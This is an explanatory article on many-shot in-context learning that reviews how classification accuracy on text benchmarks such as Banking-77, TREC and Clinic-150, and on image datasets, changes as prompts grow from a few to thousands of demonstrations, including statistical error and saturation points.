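# Many-shot in-context learning on classification benchmarks: how accuracy changes as demonstrations grow from one to thousands

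## What is many-shot in-context learning, and how is its accuracy measured?

In-context learning is a way of getting a language model to do a task by putting solved examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change, so the examples have no effect once the prompt is gone. Each example, called a demonstration or shot, consists of an input and its correct output. A few-shot prompt holds about one to ten demonstrations, while a many-shot prompt holds hundreds or thousands. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "many-shot" in this sense in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*.

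Much of the research on many-shot prompts deals with text classification, where the model has to give each text one label from a fixed set, the label space. Answers are easy to grade because each one either matches the correct label or does not. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) includes a three-shot prompt for Banking-77, a collection of questions that customers put to a bank. Its 77 labels, called intents, name what the customer wants. The three demonstrations pair "How long will my payment be pending?" with the intent "pending card payment", "My physical card is not working" with "card not working", and "i cant seem to activate card" with "activate my card". The prompt ends with the test item, "I didn't set up a direct debit payment on my account", followed by "intent:", and what the model writes next is its answer.

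This prompt contains no instruction because most of the models in the study are base models, trained to predict text, not to follow requests. It also contains no list of labels. None of the three intents shown fits a customer who disputes a direct debit, so the model has to produce the dataset's exact wording for a label it has not seen. Showing every label once would take 77 demonstrations.

### Tokens, the context window and attention

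A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Bertsch and colleagues count an average of 27.4 tokens per Banking-77 demonstration, including the label and formatting, so a thousand demonstrations take about 27,000 tokens. Counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and on what the researchers include. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) reports only 13.13 tokens per Banking-77 demonstration. But it also reports that at most 5,386 demonstrations fit into a window of 128,000 tokens, or about 24 tokens each, so the 13.13 figure presumably leaves out labels and formatting.

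The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. Bertsch and colleagues worked mainly with five models of about seven billion weights each. Llama-2 has a window of 4,096 tokens, and two versions that other groups trained further have windows of 32,000 and 80,000. Mistral-7B accepts 32,000 tokens and Qwen2.5-7B accepts 128,000. Dividing the window by the average length of a demonstration overestimates how many demonstrations fit. For Llama-2 on Banking-77, this gives 149 demonstrations, but the paper lists 100.

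Attention is the mechanism by which one part of the prompt influences another. For each token the model computes three vectors, known as a query, a key and a value (this "query" has nothing to do with the bank customer's). It compares the current token's query q with the key k of every token up to that point, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values v in proportion:

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

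Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights aⱼ sum to one, so more weight on one demonstration means less on the others. In the models covered here, attention runs only backwards, so each demonstration can draw only on earlier ones, and the test item, which comes last, can draw on all of them. The test item therefore never changes the demonstrations' keys and values, and when every test item shares the same demonstrations, the model can process them once, store the result and reuse it.

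Earlier research rarely tested many-shot prompts because context windows were too short. GPT-3, OPT and PaLM had context windows of at most 2,048 tokens, and *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual limit at about 32 demonstrations. Even at 27.4 tokens each, only 74 Banking-77 demonstrations fit in 2,048 tokens, fewer than one for each of the 77 labels. To get past this limit, Li and colleagues built EvaLM, a model that compresses distant parts of the prompt before attending to them. They trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens and tested it with up to 2,000 demonstrations.

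One of the ten datasets Li and colleagues used was TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they ask for. For each test question, they gave the smaller EvaLM, with 350 million weights, the most similar training questions as demonstrations. Accuracy peaked within 128 shots, about 2,000 tokens, and then dropped quickly. The same happened after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) on prompts with one demonstration each. When they instead tuned the model on prompts of up to 16,384 tokens, packed with demonstrations from other tasks, the peak moved to 768 shots, about 15,000 tokens. The peak also changed when they used one random set of demonstrations for all test questions. In that setting, the untuned smaller model did best at 372 shots, and an untuned model with 1.3 billion weights did best at 256. Both stayed below 50% accuracy on TREC, so their peaks are weak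 evidence about where a stronger model would stop improving.

### The datasets

Bertsch and colleagues used five classification datasets. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it and shows how long a prompt would have to be to hold all the training data.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Tokens per demonstration | Training examples | Tokens in the whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
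| TREC | questions | 6 | 22.7 | 5,452 | about 124,000 |
| TREC-fine | questions | 50 | 23.7 | 5,452 | about 129,000 |
| NLU | requests to a home assistant | 68 | 20.7 | 19,286 | about 399,000 |
| Banking-77 | customer queries to a bank | 77 | 27.4 | 10,003 | about 274,000 |
| Clinic-150 | requests in ten domains | 151 | 22.3 | 15,250 | about 340,000 |

TREC and TREC-fine contain the same questions, but TREC-fine uses more specific labels. For example, "What cathedral was Thomas Becket murdered in?" is labeled "location" in TREC and "location other" in TREC-fine. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, its compilers wrote about 500 of the questions by hand to fill out a few rare classes. One of TREC's six labels is still much rarer than the others.

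Liu, Eshghi and colleagues (2019) introduced NLU in *Benchmarking Natural Language Understanding Services for building Conversational Agents*. They collected 25,716 utterances by paying online workers to type what they would say to a home robot when, for instance, they wanted to schedule a meeting. Liu and colleagues evaluated on 64 of the 68 intents in the data, while Bertsch and colleagues kept all 68. Classes range from 24 to 5,981 utterances, according to Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*.

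That last paper introduced Clinic-150. Larson and colleagues collected 100 training queries for each of 150 intents, and added queries that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The variant in the table has 250 of these under a 151st label, "out of scope", which brings the training set from 15,000 to 15,250 queries.

In *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) designed Banking-77 to be harder than datasets whose intents span many domains. All 77 intents concern one bank's customers, and some partly overlap. For example, failed top-ups and top-ups that were reversed after going through are separate intents. Some of the labels are also wrong, which limits the accuracy any method can reach. A random guess among the 77 labels is right 1.3% of the time. Casanueva and colleagues reached 93.7% by training BERT, an older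 and much smaller language model, on the full training set.

Later benchmarks use altered versions of the same five datasets. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for long-context models, replaces the label names with numbers, so a model has to work out from the demonstrations what each number stands for. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) does the same. Scores under numbered labels are not comparable with scores under the original names.

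Papers also define "shots" differently. Bertsch and colleagues count all demonstrations in the prompt. Upasani and colleagues divide that total by the number of labels to get shots per class, so "70 shots" on Banking-77 means 70 × 77 = 5,390 demonstrations.

### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is the share of test items that the model labels correctly. Every item counts equally, so frequent labels affect accuracy the most. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight by averaging the F1 scores of all labels. A label's F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of items with that label that the model labels correctly. If 95 of 100 items have label A and 5 have label B, a model that always answers A has an accuracy of 95%. Its F1 is 0.97 for A and 0 for B, so its macro-F1 is only 0.49.

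Bertsch and colleagues computed both accuracy and macro-F1, found very similar trends, and reported accuracy. Zou and colleagues report macro-F1 for classification. Macro-F1 is imprecise on a small test sample. For example, 250 Clinic-150 items across 151 labels average fewer than two items per label.

Accuracy also depends on how researchers get a label out of the model. At each step, a model assigns a score to every token that could come next. Under free decoding, the model uses these scores to generate text without restriction, and an answer that matches no label counts as wrong, even if it is sensible. Constrained decoding prevents such answers. At each step, Bertsch and colleagues add a large constant to the scores of tokens that could still lead to a valid label, so the model can only output one of the 77 intents. This raises accuracy most when there are few demonstrations. It requires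 a complete list of labels and the ability to change token scores, but companies that sell access to their models over the internet generally don't allow such changes. The same researchers had to use free decoding when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

A simpler remedy is to list the labels in the prompt. The Banking-77 prompt in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) begins with the permitted categories and ends with the required answer format. The model then doesn't have to guess the label names, though it can still produce a label outside the list or use the wrong format.

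### How far to trust a single number

Two random sets of 50 demonstrations can give different accuracies because only one happens to cover the labels that the test items need. The order of the demonstrations also affects accuracy. Upasani and colleagues put the Banking-77 demonstrations in ten random orders at each prompt size and saw accuracy vary by 2 to 3%. Careful studies therefore repeat each measurement and average the results. Bertsch and colleagues shuffled the training set ten times and took the first n examples of each shuffle, so that every longer prompt contained the shorter ones. Zou and colleagues used three random seeds. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), a study of models that also read images, used ten fixed sets of demonstrations at each prompt size and reported the mean and standard deviation across them.

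This averaging does not remove the error that comes from testing on a limited number of items. Bertsch and colleagues tested on 250 items from each dataset, and a different 250 would have given a somewhat different accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error, the typical size of this variation, as √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n items. With p = 0.88 and n = 250, this is √(0.88 × 0.12/250) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 84% to 92%. On the full Banking-77 test set of 3,080 items (*Meta-Sel*, 2026), the standard error would be 0.6 points.

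Miller splits the error into two parts. One comes from the choice of test items, some of which are harder than others. The other comes from variation in the answers to a given item. Miller has in mind a model that answers the same question several times, but changing the demonstrations has a similar effect. With K repetitions the variance of the measured accuracy is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where x is an item's chance of a correct answer and σ² is the variance of the answers around that chance. Repetition shrinks only the second term. Suppose that 80% of the items come out right with every set of demonstrations, 4% never do, and 16% do with half of the sets. Accuracy is then 88%. One set gives the standard error of 2.1 points, ten sets bring it down to 1.7, and no number of sets brings it below 1.6. (The sum assumes that the uncertain items flip independently. In practice a poor set of demonstrations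 can pull many items down together, which adds to the error when sets are few.) Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same point about studies that rerun a model on one fixed set of questions and treat the spread as the whole of the noise. Published error bars are often too narrow in any case: *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

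The difference between two scores can be measured more precisely than either score alone if both come from the same test items. An item that is hard with 1,000 demonstrations is usually hard with 2,000, so its difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose doubling the demonstrations corrects ten of the 250 answers and spoils five, raising accuracy from 88% to 90%. The standard error of the difference would be 2.8 points if the scores came from separate samples of items, but it is 1.5 points on the same items. Wang gives a similar example using HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, two models tested on separate samples must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. If they are tested on the same problems, 8 points are enough, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

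Even in the paired comparison, the hypothetical 2-point gain is within the noise. With 250 test items, a small difference between neighbouring points on an accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence of a real change, and a 2-point gap between two papers with different test samples is weaker still. A rise of 20 or 30 points is far outside these margins. For cases in between, Bertsch and colleagues released their test samples and every individual prediction, so other researchers can run the paired comparison themselves.

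## How much does accuracy rise from one demonstration to thousands?

Accuracy on the five text datasets rises steeply as the number of randomly chosen demonstrations grows. Bertsch and colleagues tested Llama2-80k, the version of Llama-2 with an 80,000-token context window. Going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 raised its accuracy by 36.8 percentage points on average and by as much as 50.8 points. The model's best accuracies on the five datasets average 86.4%, so its average with 10 demonstrations was at most about 50%.

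### The experiment and the best accuracies

The accuracies in this experiment are averages over the ten random shuffles, with constrained decoding. Bertsch and colleagues discarded the longest 1% of demonstrations. They also kept every prompt within the model's trained window, because a model can fail on longer prompts for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations.

The context window therefore set the largest number of demonstrations. Llama-2 could fit 100 to 162, depending on the dataset, and Llama2-32k could fit 838 to 1,309. The largest prompts for Llama2-80k held 1,750 demonstrations on Banking-77 and 2,000 on the other datasets, or about 41,000 to 48,000 tokens. Comparing the three versions gives a rough idea of how much a longer window helps the same underlying model.

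The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, that three of the models reached at any prompt size.

| Dataset | Labels | Llama-2 | Llama2-80k | Qwen2.5-7B | Gain from Llama-2 to Llama2-80k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 94.7 | 7.7 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 83.4 | 15.8 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 10.6 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 31.7 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 93.2 | 28.4 |

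The gains in the last column are largest on Banking-77 and Clinic-150, where Llama-2's window held the fewest demonstrations per label (1.3 and 1, respectively). A random set that small misses many labels. If all of Clinic-150's labels were equally common, 145 random demonstrations would leave about 38% of them without an example. Constrained decoding still allows the model to output such a label, but the label's name is then the only information about it. The longer window added 10 to 16 points on TREC-fine and NLU, where Llama-2 had about 2.5 demonstrations per label, and under eight points on TREC, where it had 23.

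Some of the difference comes from the further training rather than the extra demonstrations. In prompts short enough for all three versions, Bertsch and colleagues found mostly similar accuracy, with slight improvements over Llama-2 in some settings and some losses for Llama2-32k. The effect is clearest on TREC, where Llama2-80k was at least 85.5% accurate with 75 demonstrations, while Llama-2 never exceeded 82.3% with up to 140. So at least three of the 7.7 points on TREC are due to a better model.

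The Llama-2 models' best accuracy, averaged over the five datasets, rises with window length, from 67.6% for Llama-2 to 84.1% for Llama2-32k and 86.4% for Llama2-80k. On TREC, however, Llama2-32k reached 93.1%, three points more than Llama2-80k. Mistral-7B, which has the same window length as Llama2-32k, averages 84.7%. Qwen2.5-7B averages 89.7% and has the highest accuracy on every dataset, but its half-point lead over Llama2-80k on Banking-77 is well within the noise.

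Using the best point on a noisy curve overstates a model's accuracy, because the highest of several measurements is partly due to luck. The effect is small here. At the longest prompts, the five-dataset average is 0.1 points below the best for Llama2-80k and 0.7 points below it for Qwen2.5-7B.

Accuracy also rises without constrained decoding. When Bertsch and colleagues repeated the runs on the Llama-2 family with free decoding, accuracy was lower, especially on the datasets with many labels, but followed the same general trends. Free decoding lowers accuracy most when there are few demonstrations, so the rise is probably larger without constrained decoding than with it.

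### What a doubling buys

Bertsch and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of demonstrations on a logarithmic axis, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000. A straight line on such an axis means that every doubling adds the same number of points, even though each doubling needs twice as many new demonstrations as the one before. On an ordinary axis, the same line would rise steeply at first and then look almost flat.

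Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations takes 6.6 doublings, so the average gain of 36.8 points comes to 5.5 points per doubling. The early doublings buy more than this and the late ones less. Three measurements on Banking-77 show by how much:

- Llama-2 had an accuracy of 56.4% with 100 demonstrations.
- Llama2-80k had 80.0% with 500, in a separate test of attention patterns.
- Llama2-80k had 88.0% with 1,750.

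Each doubling of the number of demonstrations added about ten points of accuracy between 100 and 500 demonstrations, but only about 4.4 points between 500 and 1,750. The first estimate comes from comparing two models, so it may be a little too high, but the slowdown is too large to be explained by that error alone.

The decline in gains is much steeper when measured per demonstration. A hundred extra demonstrations raised accuracy by about six points in the first stretch and 0.6 in the second, so someone paying for labels gets roughly a tenth of the improvement for the same money. The second stretch looks better when measured by errors, since the error rate fell by 40%, from 20% with 500 demonstrations to 12% with 1,750.

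The late doublings on the other datasets bought no more than this. On Clinic-150, Llama2-80k reached 95% of its best accuracy with 1,000 demonstrations, which leaves at most 4.5 points for the doubling to 2,000. On TREC-fine and NLU it reached that level with 500, and the two doublings from there to 2,000 added less than two points each. None of this means that long prompts did harm. Bertsch and colleagues saw accuracy rise steadily on nearly every dataset, and where a curve flattened they found small variations but no significant fall. (Other experiments do find falling curves.)

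### Six labels against fifty or more

Accuracy levels off sooner on TREC than on the other four datasets. Llama-2 came within 5% of its best accuracy with only 20 demonstrations, and Llama2-80k did so with 75. Going from 75 to 2,000 demonstrations, nearly five doublings, added at most 4.5 points for Llama2-80k, or less than one point per doubling on average. Someone who tested only on TREC could conclude that a few dozen demonstrations are enough.

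TREC-fine has the same questions as TREC but 50 labels instead of six. Llama2-80k had reached at least 85.5% on TREC with 75 demonstrations but needed 500 to pass 73% on TREC-fine, so the kind of text can't explain why TREC is easy. With random selection, an average of four demonstrations per label takes 24 demonstrations on TREC, 200 on TREC-fine, 308 on Banking-77 and 604 on Clinic-150.

Finer labels also make the task harder. With 2,000 demonstrations, or 40 per label, Llama2-80k reached only 77.2% on TREC-fine, the lowest of its five results. On Clinic-150 it reached 89.3% with only 13 per label. The number of labels therefore helps predict how many demonstrations a model can use, but is of little help in predicting its final accuracy.

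### Other language models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and later models may not gain in the same way. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* includes a partial replication with instruction-tuned open models from 2024, among them Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The replication covers Banking-77, NLU, TREC with its 50 fine labels, and two binary tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In one task the model decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun, and in the other it picks the likelier cause or effect of an event. The models answered under free decoding.

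Accuracy on these classification tasks improved steadily up to 128 demonstrations, the largest number in the study. The same models were unstable, and often got worse, when the demonstrations were worked solutions to reasoning problems such as mathematics questions.

Two features of the study limit how much it adds. At 128 demonstrations, Banking-77 has only 1.7 per label, so the test covers the steep early part of the curve and not the range of a thousand or more. The researchers also plot normalised accuracy, (x − x̄)/σ, where x is the accuracy at one prompt size, and x̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all prompt sizes. A model that goes from 80% to 82% to 84% gets the same curve as one that goes from 40% to 60% to 80%. The plots confirm the direction of the change but not its size in points, so they can't be compared with the 36.8-point gain.

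Bertsch and colleagues also tested two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, with 50 to 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150. Accuracy kept rising beyond the few-shot range but levelled off early, and part of the rise came from the models producing fewer invalid labels. This evidence is weaker than the main experiment's because they ran each prompt size once instead of ten times. Still, the results suggest that a stronger model gains less from the second thousand demonstrations on a fairly simple task, presumably because it starts closer to the maximum accuracy.

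### Image classification

Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about images in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two closed models that accept images and text, on ten classification datasets. Each demonstration consisted of an image, the possible answers and the correct one. They drew demonstrations from pools of 200 to 2,350 labelled images, balanced by class where each image had one label, and their largest prompts held almost 2,000 demonstrations. GPT-4o received fewer demonstrations than Gemini because its context window was shorter and long requests often timed out.

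The table compares zero-shot accuracy (no demonstrations) with the best accuracy reached with any number of demonstrations, in percent. CheXpert scores are macro-F1 instead, because an X-ray can show several diseases at once.

| Dataset | What the model identifies | Classes | Images in the pool | GPT-4o, zero-shot to best | Gemini 1.5 Pro, zero-shot to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | skin diseases | 7 | 805 | 34.9 to 53.6 | 33.3 to 56.5 |
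| FIVES | eye diseases | 4 | 400 | 31.7 to 37.5 | 25.8 to 55.0 |
| CheXpert | lung diseases | 5 | 200 | 28.5 to 42.5 | 22.2 to 42.2 |
| Camelyon17 | tumours | 2 | 2,000 | 77.0 to 90.0 | 71.0 to 83.0 |
| TerraIncognita | animal species | 9 | 1,035 | 29.3 to 59.3 | 59.6 to 66.7 |
| UCMerced | land use | 21 | 1,470 | 91.0 to 98.6 | 91.2 to 98.6 |
| EuroSAT | land use and land cover | 10 | 1,000 | 55.4 to 84.2 | 36.2 to 74.2 |
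| Oxford Pets | pets | 35 | 1,750 | 83.1 to 94.1 | 85.3 to 97.4 |
| DTD | textures | 47 | 2,350 | 39.3 to 74.5 | 69.9 to 83.2 |
| DrugOOD Assay | whether a drug binds | 2 | 1,600 | 50.0 to 55.0 | 48.0 to 55.5 |

Both models gained 17 points on average. On the datasets with Gemini's largest gains, most of the improvement came after the first few demonstrations. Its best accuracy on EuroSAT was 38 points above zero-shot and 31 points above its accuracy with ten demonstrations. Its best accuracy on FIVES was 29 points above zero-shot and 27 points above its accuracy with 20 demonstrations. Gemini was still improving at the largest number of demonstrations tested on five of the ten datasets (FIVES, UCMerced, EuroSAT, Oxford Pets and DTD). On the others, its accuracy peaked earlier and then stayed level or fell slightly.

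To compare rates of improvement, Jiang and colleagues fitted a line to each curve:

accuracy ≈ a₀ + b · log₁₀(N + 1)

Here N is the number of demonstrations and a₀ is the zero-shot accuracy. Adding 1 to N makes the logarithm zero when there are no demonstrations, so the line starts at a₀. The slope b is roughly the number of points gained per tenfold increase in demonstrations. For Gemini, it was 20.6 on EuroSAT, 2.0 on DrugOOD Assay and between 3 and 9 on the other eight datasets. Llama2-80k gained an average of 36.8 points on text over two tenfold increases, or 18.4 per tenfold increase. That is steeper than Gemini's slope on nine of the ten image datasets, but the comparison is loose because most of the text datasets have more labels and the text prompts didn't list them, so the first demonstrations had to supply more information.

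GPT-4o improved less evenly. On many datasets its accuracy dropped sharply with the first demonstrations, then recovered with more. On Oxford Pets its best accuracy was 11 points above zero-shot, yet its fitted slope was −3.7. A few low scores early in a curve can obscure a later gain, and a study that stopped at a handful of examples would have found that demonstrations lowered accuracy.

Neither Gemini nor GPT-4o gained clearly on DrugOOD Assay, a two-class task where guessing gives 50%. Gemini peaked at 55.5% with 40 demonstrations, but the standard error on 200 test images is 3.5 points, so this is hardly distinguishable from guessing. GPT-4o also showed no clear gain on FIVES, where its 5.8-point rise was measured on 120 test images. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, improved substantially on only four datasets: HAM10000, UCMerced, EuroSAT and DTD.

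In a later version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues added two open-weight models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, and tasks in answering questions about images and locating objects in them. Neither open-weight model benefited from the demonstrations on any of the three kinds of task, while Gemini improved substantially on all three.

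## Where does accuracy level off, and what decides the point?

Bertsch and colleagues define a model's saturation point on a dataset as the smallest number of demonstrations they tested at which it reaches 95% of its best accuracy there. The table gives the saturation points of four models. The last two columns are not in the paper. One is Llama2-80k's saturation point multiplied by the average length of a demonstration, and the other is the same saturation point divided by the number of labels.

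| Dataset | Llama-2 | Llama2-32k | Mistral-7B | Llama2-80k | Llama2-80k, in tokens | Llama2-80k, in shots per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 20 | 100 | 50 | 75 | about 1,700 | 12.5 |
| TREC-fine | 75 | 250 | 500 | 500 | about 11,900 | 10.0 |
| NLU | 100 | 500 | 250 | 500 | about 10,400 | 7.4 |
| Banking-77 | full window | 500 | 500 | 750 | about 20,600 | 9.7 |
| Clinic-150 | full window | 750 | 750 | 1,000 | about 22,300 | 6.6 |

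From TREC to Clinic-150, the number of labels grows 25-fold, and the number of demonstrations at which Llama2-80k's accuracy levels off grows 13-fold. That is about 7 to 13 demonstrations per label, so ten per label is a fair first guess for this model. The guess is rougher for the other models, because Llama2-32k levels off at 5 to 17 per label and Mistral-7B at 4 to 10.

### How to read a saturation point

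Accuracy can still rise after the saturation point. On Banking-77, Llama2-80k's best accuracy is 88.1%, and 95% of that is 83.7%. Going beyond 750 demonstrations could therefore add up to 4.4 points, which would remove more than a quarter of the remaining errors.

The points are also coarse because they all come from eight prompt sizes (20, 50, 75, 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000). An entry of 500 probably means that accuracy crossed the threshold somewhere between 250 and 500 demonstrations, which for TREC-fine is 5 to 10 per label.

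A more serious problem is that the rule measures a model only against its own final accuracy. By this rule, Llama-2 saturated on TREC-fine at 75 demonstrations, but its best accuracy, 61.4%, came with its context window full, and Llama2-80k reached 77.2%. Any curve that rises to the end of the window crosses 95% of its final value before the end. Suppose accuracy on Banking-77 rose by a steady 4.4 points with each doubling of demonstrations, the average rate between 500 and 1,750, and ended at 88% with 1,750. It would cross the 95% threshold at 875 demonstrations, one doubling before the end, without ever levelling off. Llama2-80k crossed it by 750, so its curve had begun to flatten, but only slightly.

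### Has the prompt shown the right label?

Small random sets miss many labels, which suggests that accuracy might rise only until the prompt has shown them all. The arithmetic is simple if 77 labels are equally common. One random demonstration misses a given label with probability 76/77, so the chance that a test item's label has appeared at least once among n demonstrations is

1 − (76/77)ⁿ

This is 12% after 10 demonstrations, 73% after 100, 98% after 300 and 99.9% after 500.

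Label coverage can explain part of the early rise in accuracy but almost none of the later rise. With 500 demonstrations, only 0.14% of test items have a label that is missing from the demonstrations, so adding the missing labels could raise accuracy by at most 0.14 points. But Llama2-80k gained eight points on Banking-77 between 500 and 1,750 demonstrations.

Label coverage doesn't explain all the early errors either. With 100 demonstrations, Llama-2 was 56.4% accurate, although about 73% of the test items would have had their label in the prompt. It therefore got at least 16% of the test items wrong even though their label was in the prompt.

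Labels are less evenly distributed in real datasets than in this example, so a random set of demonstrations can miss the rare ones. The rarest intent in the NLU dataset has 24 of the 25,716 utterances, and 500 random demonstrations would include it only about 37% of the time. Missing it barely affects accuracy, though, because only about one test item in a thousand has that intent.

The benchmark *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) avoids the coverage problem by building its Banking-77 prompts from rounds of 77 demonstrations, one for each label. Llama2-32k was 30.2% accurate after one round, 70.4% after two and 77.2% after five. The second round raised accuracy by 40 points although it added no new labels. Part of that gain may come from the model learning to write the labels correctly. The test apparently let models generate any text instead of restricting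 them to valid labels, since several scored exactly 0, while random guessing among valid labels would give 1.3%. The 77.2% accuracy with 385 demonstrations is just below the 78.3% that counts as saturation for the same model in Bertsch and colleagues' experiment, which is consistent with the saturation point of 500 demonstrations they found for it.

Zou and colleagues separated labels from examples in another way, by replacing the demonstrations most similar to the test item with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. Performance on classification tasks fell, but by less than when they removed the similar demonstrations without replacing them. So it helps to have the label in the prompt, and it helps more when its examples resemble the test item.

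Accuracy may keep rising after 300 demonstrations because the model needs several examples of a label before it can use it reliably. If it needs five, and all 77 labels are equally common, only 35% of the labels would have enough examples after 300 random demonstrations, but 97% would after 750. Five is an arbitrary number, but any such minimum would make the saturation point rise with the number of labels, as it does in the table. Banking-77 plausibly requires several examples per label because, as Casanueva and colleagues point out, individual words do not always reveal the intent. A model could learn little about the difference between a failed top-up and a reversed one from a single example of each.

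### Removing half of the labels

The five datasets differ in more than the number of labels, so the table alone can't show that this number decides the saturation point. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by deleting a random half of a dataset's labels, together with their examples, and measuring the saturation point again. They averaged the results over three random halves. Merging labels, as TREC does with those of TREC-fine, is a different change because it also removes the need for fine distinctions.

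The next table gives the saturation point as a percentage of the full window, first with all labels and then with half of them.

| Dataset | Llama-2 | Llama2-32k | Llama2-80k | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 14 to 25 | 9 to 2 | 4 to 2 | 4 to 6 |
| TREC-fine | 57 to 81 | 24 to 28 | 25 to 32 | 46 to 33 |
| NLU | 62 to 81 | 38 to 17 | 25 to 27 | 19 to 37 |
| Banking-77 | 100 to 88 | 60 to 38 | 43 to 29 | 58 to 36 |
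| Clinic-150 | 100 to 64 | 64 to 35 | 50 to 23 | 62 to 57 |

Only four of the 20 figures fell by half or more, and eight rose, whereas all would have halved if the number of labels were the only cause. The expected drop is clear only on the two datasets with the most labels, where all eight figures fell. On Llama2-80k, the saturation point fell from 43% to 29% of the window on Banking-77 but rose from 25% to 32% on TREC-fine.

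The rise on TREC-fine from 25% to 32% of the window is weak evidence against the label explanation. It is about a third of a doubling, and Llama2-80k gained less than two points per doubling there after 500 demonstrations, so an error of less than one point in the measured accuracy could produce it. The Banking-77 shift is harder to dismiss as measurement error because it corresponds to between two and three points and goes in the same direction for all four models.

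But the falls on Banking-77 and Clinic-150 may not be due to the number of labels alone. A random half of the labels can leave out one of two that the model often confuses, which makes the task easier. Bertsch and colleagues averaged over three halves to moderate this effect, but averaging can't remove it, because a random half keeps on average only about a quarter of the confusable pairs. On a dataset with overlapping intents like Banking-77, the earlier saturation could come from fewer labels, fewer near-duplicates among them, or both.

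Results from another task also suggest that the number of labels is part of the cause. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested several models on detecting illicit promotion with up to 128 shots. With two classes, most of the gain came within the first 16 to 32 shots. With more classes, no model had clearly levelled off by 128 shots, and Llama and Mistral were still improving almost linearly. If these counts are totals across all classes, the two-class result is 8 to 16 shots per label, close to the range for Llama2-80k.

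### A much later plateau on Banking-77

Upasani and colleagues place the plateau on Banking-77 at about 50 to 70 shots per class, or 3,850 to 5,390 demonstrations. That is five to seven times the 750 demonstrations at which Llama2-80k levelled off. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with a 128,000-token window. The two studies differ in their definition of a plateau, the prompt sizes they tested, their model and their decoding method.

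The definition matters because Upasani and colleagues describe a curve that rises steadily and then flattens, but they apply no numerical threshold. In a run with demonstrations drawn at random from the whole training set, the model was 80.8% accurate at 50 shots per class and 82.3% at 70. Under the 95% rule, accuracy above 78.2% counts as saturated, so the model reached saturation at or before 50 shots per class.

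The prompt sizes the paper lists, which are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 50 and 70 shots per class, don't show how much earlier the model levelled off. There are no sizes between 385 and 3,850 demonstrations (5 and 50 shots per class), a range that includes 750. A model that levelled off at ten shots per class would look the same at these sizes as one that levelled off at 50.

The evidence for a plateau after 50 shots is also weak. It rests on two prompt sizes, and the researchers could not test a larger one because 5,390 demonstrations filled the context window. The 1.5-point gain between the two sizes corresponds to about three points per doubling, which is not flat, but it is smaller than the 2 to 3% by which accuracy varied when the researchers reordered the demonstrations. The results are therefore consistent with either a plateau or a slow rise.

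Zou and colleagues tested a 4-bit compressed version of the same model at every doubling of context length from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. They averaged its scores over five tasks on which similar examples help most, including Banking-77, Clinic-150 and TREC with its 50 fine labels. The average was 66.2 at 16,000 tokens, 70.0 at 32,000 and 70.6 at 64,000, then fell at 128,000. Under the 95% rule, the model saturated at 32,000 tokens, which would hold roughly 1,350 Banking-77 demonstrations, or 17 per label. The five-task average can't show where the model saturates on Banking-77 alone, but nothing in it suggests that this model needs 50 demonstrations per label.

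The model itself is an unlikely cause for another reason. In *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B reached 91% accuracy with 2,400 random Banking-77 demonstrations, about 31 per label, and constrained decoding. That is nearly nine points above the instruction-tuned version at 70 shots per class. In Upasani and colleagues' test, the base version reached only 33.9% at 50 shots per class and 35.9% at 70. Xiao and colleagues also appear to have used the base version, so the weights were almost the same and can't explain a difference that large. Decoding and prompt wording probably can, although Upasani and colleagues' prompts were also longer.

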